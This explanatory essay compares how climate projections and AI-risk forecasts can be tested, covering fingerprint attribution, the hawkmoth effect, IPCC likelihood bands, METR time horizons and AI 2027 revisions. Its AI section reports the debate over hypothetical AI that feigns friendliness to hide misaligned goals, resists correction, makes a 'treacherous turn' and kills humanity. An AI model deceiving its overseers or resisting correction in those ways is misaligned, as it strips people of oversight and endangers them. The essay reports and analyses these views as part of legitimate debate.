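However, the test provides little evidence about how much the surface will warm. The stratosphere cools within months of an increase in carbon dioxide, before the surface has warmed much, and Sherwood and colleagues counted that response as part of the forcing. The stratosphere would cool whether the planet's sensitivity was 2 °C or 5 °C. The test supports the physics behind F, but most of the uncertainty is in λ.

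### Whether the human share has passed a severe test

To estimate how much of the warming people caused, scientists compare observations with the pattern, or "fingerprint", that each possible cause should leave. The IPCC described the standard method in an appendix to its 2007 report. In simplified form,

observed change = a × greenhouse pattern + b × aerosol pattern + c × natural pattern + internal variability.

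Climate models supply the patterns, and a statistical fit finds the values of a, b and c that best match the observations. Scientists then check whether the remaining difference is small enough to be internal variability.

The severe-test standard behind Katzav's 2013 objection comes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. Suppose the fingerprint method would attribute more than half of the warming to people in 40% of cases where they had caused less than half. Passing the test would then be weak evidence that people caused more than half, however well the pattern fitted. Scientists can't tell whether the true error rate is 40% or 1% without knowing how large internal variability can be, so Katzav wanted them to examine it more closely.

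He had proposed a similar standard for projections two years earlier, in *Should we assess climate model predictions in light of severe tests* (2011). He suggested grading each projection by how well it, or the model behind it, had withstood severe tests. A model would earn credit for reproducing data that were relevant to the projection and that it was unlikely to match otherwise. A model tuned to past warming therefore earns little credit for matching it. Unlike a Bayesian assessment, this standard does not require a prior probability for the claim.

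Dethier (2025), in *Stability, Robustness Reasoning, and Measuring the Human Contribution to Warming*, answers Katzav with newer evidence. Three leading studies put human-caused warming by 2010–2019 at 1.03, 1.06 and 1.11 °C, compared with an observed 1.06 °C. The studies handled internal variability in very different ways, but Dethier argues that their agreement does not show that their estimates of it are sound, because the results would probably have agreed even if those estimates had been wrong.

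In 2021, Sebastian Sippel and colleagues deliberately put too much variability into the calculation of how much warming people have caused. Studies typically find that people caused at least about 85% of the warming from 1980 to 2019. When Sippel and colleagues doubled the main patterns of variability, or used the models with the most variability, that lower limit hardly changed. When they did both at once, it fell to about 70%.

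This is the kind of test Katzav asked for. If the result depended on underestimating internal variability, exaggerating that variability should have overturned it, but even the extreme case attributed well over half of the warming to people. However, the test covers 1980 to 2019, while Katzav was discussing warming since 1950. Doubling the known patterns of variability also would not reveal a slow ocean fluctuation missing from every model. Dethier accepts that the attribution could be wrong in other ways, and that fingerprint studies based on a single model often fail consistency checks or cannot separate human from natural causes.

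As a further check, scientists can use the estimated human share to calculate the transient climate response. Two studies did this and got about 1.8 °C. Estimates from physical theory, thermometer records and volcanic eruptions range from 1.9 to 2.0 °C. Dethier finds the agreement only mildly encouraging, because it isn't clear how far apart the figures would have been if the attribution were wrong.

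The methods have also changed since the studies Katzav examined. In *Calibrating Statistical Tools*, Dethier (2022) describes how scientists revised the statistics over 25 years, mainly to remove the most troublesome sources of error, and compares this process to gradually calibrating a measuring instrument.

### Right for the right reasons

A climate model can match the past because its errors cancel out, and people want to use models outside the range in which they have been tested. Reto Knutti therefore wrote in 2018 that models must "do the right thing for the right reason". On his view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scientists have to understand which processes will produce the change they want to project and how well the model represents those processes.

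Suppose two models both reproduce the past rainfall of a dry region. In one, winds bring moisture from the right ocean at the right time of year. In the other, too little moisture arrives, but a faulty cloud formula turns too much of it into rain. Comparing rainfall totals would not reveal the error, but the two models may respond very differently if warming shifts the winds. In 2022, the philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh proposed that scientists evaluate a model by its "dynamical adequacy" for a particular feature of the climate, such as the change in a region's rainfall. Like other tests of adequacy for purpose, this one judges a model for a stated use, but it mainly examines the processes that produce the model's results.

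Scientists who defend a model by checking its physical processes also have to say more precisely what would count against it. If they trust a projection of drier summers because they expect a certain shift in the winds, observations of the winds can count against the projection before the rainfall trend is clear. This approach is less useful where scientists do not know which processes matter, and it requires observations of those processes, which are often scarcer than records of temperature or rainfall.

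### Models that learn from past data

Some recent models learn from records of past weather instead of using explicit physical equations. Several of them now forecast the weather at least as well as conventional models, with a fraction of the computation. Kelp, Arzani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Governance of AI Models in Earth Science*, warn that this skill does not show whether a model will stay reliable in a changing climate. A conventional model's equations for energy and mass still apply in a warmer world, but a learned model may rely on a relationship that held only during the period covered by its training data.

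Ground-level ozone tends to be high on hot days, so a learned model could forecast it well from temperature alone, then fail when emissions fell or wildfire smoke altered the chemistry. Researchers have found a similar weakness in Aurora, a Microsoft weather model, after its developers adapted it to forecast air pollution. The adapted model forecasts individual pollutants skilfully up to five days ahead, but it does not preserve the chemical relationship between ozone and nitrogen oxides. Learned models have also forecast record-breaking extremes less accurately than physics-based models.

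The contrast is a matter of degree, because conventional models also contain cloud formulas that modellers partly fit to observations. Researchers are also trying out machine-learned formulas for small processes inside models that keep the physical equations for the large-scale flow. Such a model can still go wrong if a learned formula fails in a warmer climate, but the physical equations limit how much of the model depends on past data alone.

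Kelp and colleagues would rather test a learned model after training than rely on training it to obey physical laws. They doubt that such training would be enough, since scientists know only some of the relevant relationships and imposing them has not consistently improved accuracy. To test a model, a researcher could raise the temperature in its input and check whether humidity responds as thermodynamics requires. A correct response would not prove that the model uses the right mechanism, but a wrong one would reveal a fault that did not show in its forecasts of ordinary weather.

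## Whether projections give probabilities or only possibilities

The evidence against some futures, such as a century of high emissions with hardly any warming, is much stronger than the evidence for favoring any one of the remaining futures over another. The IPCC nevertheless attaches probabilities to ranges of future warming. Some philosophers and climate scientists who accept that people are warming the planet think these probabilities go beyond what the evidence supports, so they partly agree with the critics.

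### From a spread of models to a probability

Suppose 25 models follow the same emissions path and project 3 °C of warming on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. To turn this into a probability, a statistician has to assume something about how the models relate to the real climate. Dethier's *Ensembles as Evidence, Not Experts* describes two common assumptions. One is that the models scatter around the truth, like repeated measurements of a table. The standard error of their average is then 0.5/√25, or 0.1 °C, which gives a 95% chance that the true warming lies between about 2.8 and 3.2 °C. The other is that the real climate is like one more draw from the same population as the models, which gives a 95% range of about 2 to 4 °C. Adding models keeps narrowing the first range but not the second. Dethier considers the second assumption more realistic, and it fits Schmidt and Rahmstorf's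 comparison of the real climate to a single throw of a die.

Both assumptions treat the models as a random sample, which they are not. The models may also all omit the same process. If each of the 25 lacked one that adds 1 °C, their standard deviation would still be 0.5 °C, but the real warming of 4 °C would be at the edge of the wider range. David Stainforth and colleagues argued in 2007 that uncertainty about the future climate is deeper than precise probabilities imply, and that projections show only what is possible on current understanding. In a recent essay summarised by the Grantham Research Institute (2025), Stainforth still argues that the climate is too complex to model accurately, and that researchers should concentrate on understanding the uncertainty.

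Katzav, in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, gives a real example of a shared limitation. A large system of currents carries warm water north through the Atlantic. Around 2010, the leading models could simulate its collapse this century only if modellers added about ten times the amount of fresh water that, by the best estimates, had caused past collapses. Nobody had a well-supported estimate of how this flaw affected the projections. So the rarity of collapse in those models was poor evidence that collapse was improbable.

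Dethier defends probabilities by pointing out how little scientists can learn from a single model. If one model gives a climate sensitivity of 2.5 °C and its typical error is 0.25 °C, the chance that the true value exceeds 3 °C is about 2%, assuming all values were equally likely beforehand. If its typical error is 0.5 °C, the chance is 16%. Scientists seldom know a model's typical error, but the spread of an ensemble is some evidence about it. Dethier treats the resulting distribution like a thermometer reading, which scientists still have to interpret in light of what else they know. The argument is a good reason to calculate such distributions during research, but it doesn't justify giving them to a water company unadjusted.

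### A small error in the equations

Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that even a tiny flaw in a model can ruin its probabilities. Their example is a pond of fast-breeding fish. Let x be the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold. An apprentice predicts next week's share with the equation

y = 4x(1 − x).

The true value, known only to an all-knowing demon, simplifies to 0.98y + 0.02y². The apprentice's prediction for the following week is off by at most 0.005.

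But the apprentice's equation is chaotic, and a small difference doubles every week on average. Starting from a share of 0.3, the two equations agree to within 0.01 for five weeks, but by the tenth week the apprentice predicts 0.04 and the true share is 0.35.

Chaos would prevent exact forecasts even with the right equation, because nobody can count the fish perfectly. The usual remedy is to run the equation from many slightly different starting values and treat the share of runs that reach a given result as its probability. Frigg and colleagues did this with 1,024 starting values for each equation. After four weeks the two sets of results still looked similar, but after eight weeks they hardly overlapped, so the apprentice gave high probabilities to things that would not happen. They repeated the comparison for 2,048 different starting distributions. At eight weeks the apprentice's probabilities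 were about right in only a quarter of cases, and in almost half they were as misleading as in the first example.

Even the four-week probabilities were not good enough to bet on. Frigg and colleagues imagined that the apprentice opened a casino and used them to set the odds, so that a winning one-pound bet on an event with a probability of 25% paid four pounds. The gamblers knew nothing the apprentice did not. Each staked a tenth of their money on events with probabilities in a fixed range. Most of the 2,048 simulated casinos, each starting with a million pounds, went bankrupt within a few rounds, and the last closed after 40. An insurer who set premiums using a slightly wrong model could fail in the same way.

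Frigg and colleagues call this the hawkmoth effect, after the butterfly effect, in which a small error in the starting state grows. They were especially worried about UKCP09, a set of official British projections that gave probabilities for such things as the temperature on the hottest day in central London in 2080. They added that their argument casts no doubt on the reality of human-caused climate change.

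### Whether the climate resembles the pond

Goodwin and Winsberg (2016), in *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, reply that this is an argument by analogy, and that much climate modelling differs from the pond in ways that matter. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, examine the theorems about structural stability to which Frigg and colleagues had appealed. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if small changes to its equations leave its overall pattern of behaviour intact. It is unstable if even one neighbouring set of equations behaves differently, and the theorems do not indicate how large the forecasting errors would be. The solar system is structurally unstable, yet astronomers predict its motions very well.

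Nabergall and colleagues also object that a small error after one step is weak evidence that two equations are alike, because mixing a little of any function into an equation still leaves the one-step error small. This is true in general but does little to weaken the pond example, where the true value is never more than 2% below the apprentice's.

Their better evidence comes from modellers, who report that small changes, such as retuning a parameter, usually make little difference to a model's climate. Large differences tend to come from new physics. A model that lacked the chemical reactions on polar clouds would not have produced the ozone hole, whatever its starting state. There are exceptions, such as the programming corrections that doubled the Hamburg model's sensitivity. Nabergall and colleagues mention Hurricane Sandy, in 2012, as a case in which modest differences between two weather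 models were decisive. A week or more ahead, the European forecasts showed the storm hitting New York, while the American ones showed it heading out to sea.

After 16 and 32 weeks, the apprentice's probabilities for the pond looked similar to the true ones again, because chaos had spread both sets of results across the whole range. Climate projections concern long-run statistics like these. Frigg and colleagues reply that other systems need not behave this way, and that a climate under changing forcing has no fixed long-run pattern to settle into. But the planet's energy balance limits how far the global average temperature can drift, and the pond has no equivalent limit. The hawkmoth effect is therefore a weak objection to a projection of global warming over several decades, but a much stronger one to a probability for London's hottest day in 2080. Frigg and colleagues accept that the problem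 gets worse as forecasts become more detailed.

They want modellers to show that a model is structurally stable before using it for prediction. Nabergall and colleagues think this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, and would examine each kind of projection separately. The dispute continues, with Frigg and Smith (2022) maintaining in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* that the criticisms fail. The outcome matters less to someone using a regional projection than one might expect, because Nabergall and colleagues concede that even the best models are unsuitable for some policy-relevant projections. They blame coarse grids and poorly understood processes rather than tiny errors in the equations.

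### Reporting only what is possible

Katzav thinks scientists should treat most projections as possibilities. He counts an outcome as a real possibility if it is compatible with the basic way the climate works and nobody knows that it will not happen. Scientists could also rank some possibilities as more remote than others. He argues that any probabilities based on the models' past successes are unreliable by an unknown amount, because scientists need the same models to judge what those successes imply. Dethier had objected that all models simplify, and that critics need a specific reason to distrust each estimate. Katzav answers that such reasons are widespread, because errors in how models represent internal variability and clouds affect most projections.

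The philosopher Gregor Betz thinks that even possibility is hard to establish. He requires a possible outcome to be consistent with all our background knowledge, but models contain assumptions we know to be false, so the outcomes they project may fail that test. For example, a model whose grid flattens a mountain range might project heavy rain in a valley that the mountains keep dry. Katzav requires consistency only with the basics of our background knowledge, partly because he thinks scientists could seldom apply Betz's stricter standard.

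Some climate scientists already describe possibilities without assigning them probabilities. In the storyline approach, they work out what one or a few future climates would be like in a particular place, including improbable ones that would do great harm. For example, city planners might ask how their drains would handle a past storm if it happened again over a warmer sea.

The main objection to reporting only possibilities is that it leaves out things we know. Climate sensitivities of 3 °C and 6 °C may both be possible, but Sherwood and colleagues' evidence makes 3 °C far more probable. Katzav could rank 6 °C as a remote possibility, but the ranking would not show how remote it is.

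The climate scientist David Frame and colleagues objected in 2007 that possibilities do little to help people make decisions. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) describes rules for deciding without probabilities. An invented choice between moderate and deep cuts in emissions can illustrate these rules, using figures that combine the cost of the cuts with the damage from warming.

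| | Cost if the climate is less sensitive | Cost if it is more sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate cuts | 1 | 10 |
| Deep cuts | 7 | 8 |

Under the maximin rule, a government chooses the option with the best worst case. It therefore chooses deep cuts, which cost 8 at worst, over moderate cuts, which can cost 10. Under the minimax-regret rule, it chooses the option with the smallest possible excess cost over what would have been best in hindsight. It therefore chooses moderate cuts, which can cost at most 2 more than the better option, while deep cuts can cost 6 more.

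Frame and colleagues' objection is therefore too strong, but the results of both rules depend on which possibilities are listed. If we add a third possibility in which moderate cuts cost 30 and deep cuts 12, the regret rule favours deep cuts, however improbable that outcome is. With only the original two possibilities, a government that wanted the lowest average cost would choose moderate cuts if the chance of the more sensitive climate was below 75%. It would only need to know whether the probability was above or below that figure.

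### What the IPCC means by "likely"

The IPCC takes a middle course and gives probabilities as broad bands. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. For its 2013 report, it fitted a statistical distribution to the CMIP5 projections of global temperature and took the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which contains 90% of the distribution. But the IPCC used expert judgement to rate this range as only "likely" to contain the real change under a given scenario, allowing up to about a one-in-three chance that the change would fall outside it.

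This is a large reduction in confidence. Suppose the models' range is 3 to 5 °C and the true probability that the outcome falls inside it is exactly 66%. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve centred on 4 °C, that curve must be about 1.7 times as wide as the models' own. A range with a 90% chance of containing the outcome would then run from about 2.3 to 5.7 °C.

The IPCC did not calculate the 66% from a record of past projections, so a critic can reasonably ask why it was not 50% or 80%. Katzav would say that nobody can know the right figure. But reporting the models' 90% unchanged would have meant assuming that the models share no important error, and reporting only possibilities would have ignored the physical evidence and the models' record on global temperature. For global temperature, the IPCC's approach seems the most defensible of the three options, as long as readers treat the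 66% as a judgement. It is harder to defend for local rainfall, where the models have a much weaker record.

### Equal and unequal votes

Until recently, scientists usually gave every model in an ensemble equal weight, a practice known as model democracy. They had no agreed way to identify the best model, and the average of many models often matched past observations better than the individual models did. Manski points out that the average's better match may follow from algebra alone. Suppose the true warming is 3 °C and two models project 4 and 6 °C. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. The models' average projection is 5 °C, with a squared error of 4. Whenever models disagree, the squared error of their average projection is lower than the average of their squared errors. In this example, the average projection is still 2 °C too hot and less accurate than the better model.

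In its 2021 report, the IPCC used studies that weighted the models unequally for a few quantities, including global temperature, after many of the newest models had simulated implausibly fast warming. Weighting can make a large difference. If three models project 2, 3 and 5 °C, the equal-weight average is 3.3 °C. Weights of 40%, 50% and 10% lower it to 2.8 °C.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scientists often have several reasonable ways to choose the weights, which can give different results. For example, a centre that weighted models by past warming would project less warming than one that used Gyuleva and colleagues' radiation test, which favours the hotter models. Unequal weights can correct for known faults but not for a process that every model omits.

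### Whether a wide range protects a claim from refutation

Forecasts with wide ranges and modest probabilities can still be tested by scoring many of them together. A wider range rules out fewer outcomes, and a single miss cannot refute a claim that an outcome was 66% likely. But suppose a forecaster calls 20 ranges "likely", on unrelated questions, and only eight contain the outcome. If each range really had a 66% chance of containing it, eight or fewer would do so less than 2% of the time.

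Because "likely" means at least 66%, 20 successes out of 20 would not contradict the IPCC's wording, though they would suggest that the forecaster had been too cautious. A score that penalises wide ranges can detect such caution. Statisticians often use one that adds the width of the range to a penalty if the outcome falls outside it, so lower scores are better. For a 66% range, the penalty is about six times the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the range. If the outcome is 3 °C, a range of 2.5 to 3.5 °C scores 1 and a range of 1 to 5 °C scores 4. If the outcome is 4 °C, the narrow range also scores about 4. The wide range does better only if the narrow one misses by more than half a degree.

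This works best with many separate outcomes. Projections of temperature, sea ice and sea level for the 2090s would probably fail together, so they would count as far fewer than three tests. Scientists can score shorter-term projections for many places and variables much sooner, but good scores would not show that the ranges for the 2090s are wide enough.

Claims that something is possible are even harder to refute than claims about its probability. If the Atlantic currents do not collapse this century, that alone will not show that a scientist was wrong to call collapse possible, though new knowledge could show that it had been impossible. To make a list of possibilities testable, scientists would have to say that it is complete. An outcome missing from the list would then count against it.

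Frigg and colleagues tried a form of hedging in their casino by limiting the odds the apprentice offered, however improbable the model made an event. When the maximum payout was 20 pounds per pound staked, two of the nine gamblers still made money from the casino, but a maximum of five kept it in business. They suggest measuring the model's inadequacy by how far the odds must be reduced. They could find the necessary reduction only by playing many rounds against the true equation, and nobody has a comparable record for projections to the end of the century.

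## The same charge against AI risk, and whether AI forecasts can be checked

People who warn that AI could kill everyone face the question that Pielke put to climate scientists. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen asked what their testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that AI was becoming dangerous. He thought they had little to offer in reply except that nobody could prove them wrong. He also discussed the essay in a podcast, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023).

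Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), founders of the AI company Mechanize, made the charge in more detail in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They were replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI trained by anything like present methods will end up with preferences very unlike ours, and that once it is more powerful than humans, it will kill us as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that also makes testable predictions about earlier, weaker systems, rather than for evidence from a hostile superintelligence. They call a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". They add that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor that such capable systems would be easy to make friendly, and afterwards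 maintained that their theory had been compatible with both.

In the strict sense, the charge of unfalsifiability fails here, as it did for climate projections. The book's thesis is a conditional prediction, and if people built a superintelligence by present methods and survived, that would refute it. It is much harder to dismiss the complaints that the test comes too late and that defenders explain away every failure.

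One exchange shows how hard it is to say what counts as explaining away evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody believes this without specific evidence. Suppose a safe AI would behave well in 99% of conversations, and a dangerous one, trained to seem pleasant, in 95%. One good conversation would then favour safety by only 1.04 to 1, while one bad conversation would favour danger by 5 to 1. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore consistently give bad behaviour more weight than good, but they can't dismiss good behaviour entirely, since a hundred independent good conversations would favour safety by about 60 to 1. The real figure is lower, because conversations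 with one model all reflect the same training and so are far from independent.

### Putting a number on extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to the probabilities people assign to this risk. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group called a reference class. Extinction by AI has no useful reference class. People have suggested using animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from either about losing control of a superintelligent AI.

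A good theory can make up for a missing reference class. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can calculate from them how often a huge one should occur. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory of AI, which leaves only judgement, and judgements differ widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which AI experts and expert forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more.

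Track records are unlikely to settle this, because they are a poor test of how well someone forecasts rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better score, we would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, an essay by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. It would take 50 years on average to arrive, and until then the people who said 0% would have a better record than those who said 2%.

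Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not use such numbers as a reason to restrict AI development. They also say restrictions would probably increase the risk. A reader commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that a policy would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor do accept forecasts of milestones, such as benchmark scores and economic effects. These are not unique or rare events, so a forecaster can build a track record.

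### How defenders reply

Yudkowsky answers the demand for earlier predictions by saying that an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it. That is sometimes true. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour. Someone who cannot guess a strong chess program's next move can still be sure of losing to it. But this confidence comes from a long record with other atoms and other games. Climate scientists can also project average conditions in 2100 without knowing next month's weather, but their projections cover 2040 and 2070 too. Defenders can fairly decline to predict arbitrary details, but a theory that makes someone nearly certain of the outcome should normally imply something distinctive about the years before it.

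Defenders also say that the optimists' view is just as untested. Two people watching a burning room with a dog inside might both expect the fire to spread, while only one expects the dog to die. Until it's clear whether the dog survives, they predict the same observations, so the evidence can't favor either view and the Bayes factor between them stays at 1. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found a similar pattern in the real debate. The study used language models to extract the reasoning behind 209 conclusions about extinction risk from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. The two sides disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, but rarely about current facts.

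This symmetry leaves open what to believe in the meantime. Barnett and colleagues start from the historical record, in which engineers made cars, planes and successive language models safer by fixing problems as they appeared. Yudkowsky and Soares think this record is a poor guide to a technology that could resist being fixed.

The last reply is that it would be too dangerous to wait and see whether the forecasts are right. The Samotsvety essay notes that questions such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity "don't resolve until it's already too late". Governments face a similar problem with projections for 2100, but the planet warms gradually, and the first degree of warming has already partly tested the models. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI will allow such a partial test. They write that before a certain point an AI is too weak to kill us or resist correction, and that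 after that point every safety method has to work the first time. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line. They point to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar stage, in which people can notice failures and correct them.

The Samotsvety essay gives the critics some support. It says that some people's views about AI are unfalsifiable until a "treacherous turn", in which an AI that had behaved well turns on humanity, and that these views imply too little about the near future to bet on. MIRI's series of debates in late 2021 did not lead to the large bets one might have expected.

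### Capabilities, misbehaviour and catastrophe

Warnings about AI usually combine three claims: that its capabilities will grow quickly, that systems trained by present methods misbehave in ways their developers did not intend, and that later systems will cause a catastrophe. Researchers can study misbehaviour in present systems by experiment, but nobody has observed the catastrophe. The claim about capabilities most resembles a projection of global temperature, because people have published numerical forecasts for specific dates, some of which have passed.

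The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It gives an AI the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the AI's chance of success falls as the tasks take the professionals longer. The AI's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

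In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It had grown from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, a summary of METR's paper. METR also noted that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's later update, explains that only six data points supported this.

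Later measurements show that the headline seven-month doubling time was too slow and the tentative four-month one was about right. Starting from 50 minutes in February 2025, the seven-month rate gives 1.4 hours by August 2025, and the four-month rate gives 2.2 hours. METR measured GPT-5, released that August, at about 2.3 hours. The later update put the doubling time since 2024 at about three and a half months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with about 3.3-fold in the original estimate.

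A forecast like this is much quicker to test than a climate projection. After 15 months, a horizon that doubles every four months would be three times as long as one that doubles every seven. Even a rough measurement could distinguish the two, whereas it takes decades to distinguish 0.1 °C of warming per decade from 0.2 °C.

However, METR's tasks are becoming a less reliable measure. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that the tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The tasks are also tidier than most real work. METR's *Notes*, a list of its informal research, includes a study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real software problems. The study found that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests.

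The time-horizon forecast is also only a trend line. A climate model includes physics that should still hold when the forcing changes, but METR's curve doesn't explain why horizons grow. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the time horizons of AI models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. But growth that will eventually level off can look exponential at first, and METR notes that small differences in the early data would then imply very different ceilings.

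The experts and expert forecasters in the XPT, who relied on judgement, underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute found this in 2025 when it scored their answers to questions about the near future. Both groups had thought it unlikely, for example, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

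In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over the work of AI research. One of its forecasts concerned the 80% time horizon, the length of task at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time. The forecast used a superexponential curve, on which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before, and which reached four hours by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 appeared, the forum user tdko noted in *tdko's shortform* that its 80% time horizon was 25 minutes. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench, the forecast score for the end of August was 85%. The best score was about 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out, so roughly half of the expected gain had occurred.

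Critics also objected that the timeline model fitted past data poorly. An invented curve of the same type shows how that can happen. Let the horizon be 50 minutes in February 2025, let the next doubling take 4.5 months, and let each doubling take 10% less time than the last. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.10 = 45 months,

so the horizon becomes infinite in November 2028. The starting horizon does not appear in this sum. If it had been 50 seconds rather than 50 minutes, the date would be the same. Run backwards, the curve reaches two seconds in mid-2017, more than a year before GPT-2 existed. If each doubling takes only 6.5% less time than the last, the curve passes through GPT-2 at about the right date, but the horizon then becomes infinite two years later, in late 2030. A small change made to improve the hindcast can thus move the forecast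 a long way.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged part of the problem in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, writing that their reliance on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". They did not know what horizon, if any finite one, an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, and people disagreed strongly about whether growth would be superexponential. They therefore added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. A METR researcher also built a simpler version of the model, with only eight parameters, which put the near-complete automation of AI research at about 2032.

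The project's dates keep moving. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because new models had continued the faster trend. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger change in November. All of them now expected that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. In August, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

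Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it historically had, and that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of AI 2027. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration across that range, it would be speeding up progress by a factor of between about 1.2 and 2.4, so the five-month lead is much less certain than it sounds.

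The 80% is also open to dispute. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's rate of improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had roughly doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's once, in late 2025. The index combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's change came when it began using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train models to reason at length. Nobody attributed that change to help from AI, and Anthropic's may have had the same cause.

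Forecasters can revise a forecast without explaining away its failure. The AI Futures Project published each version with a date, and called the latest acceleration "very unexpected". Critics can score the old versions separately, as Hausfather and colleagues did with old climate projections. The November version will be easy to judge, because it will have been badly wrong if 2027 ends without such an AI and nobody has deliberately slowed development.

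### Whether compute can play the part of forcing

Hausfather and colleagues separated a climate model's errors from errors in its assumed emissions by dividing warming by the change in forcing. The obvious counterpart to forcing in AI is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A forecaster who correctly predicted how capability responds to compute, but overestimated how much compute companies would buy, could then get credit for the first prediction.

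The difficulty is that the effect of compute keeps changing. Carbon dioxide absorbs the same infrared wavelengths today as it did in 1988, but better algorithms and data let developers get the same performance from less compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every six to eight months. If it halves every eight months, the same performance needs only an eighth as much compute after two years.

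Forecasters deal with this by using effective compute:

effective compute = operations performed × efficiency.

The AI Futures Project builds its model around this quantity. It would make a good forcing if someone measured efficiency independently of the capabilities it is meant to explain. Suppose a forecaster expected a certain score to require ten times more compute, but a developer reached it with no increase. If the forecaster infers from the score that efficiency must have risen tenfold, the corrected forecast will match the score perfectly, as it would have matched any other. This cannot happen with greenhouse gases, because their concentrations can be measured independently of temperature.

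Researchers can measure training efficiency independently on a small scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using combinations of the public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and compared them at equal compute. Better data had made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times more efficient. Climate scientists can't run a controlled experiment like this on the planet. But the largest runs in the study used only 10^19 operations, and efficiency may improve at a different rate in training runs millions of times larger.

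### A trend that changed its rate

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published loss figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed loss as a measure that developers could share.

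*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The paper places the break where it fits best, which makes it easier to find some change in slope but is unlikely to produce one this large. Over nine months, the old line implies a fall of 0.017 and the new one 0.117, so anyone who had extended the 2022 to 2025 trend would have been badly wrong within a year.

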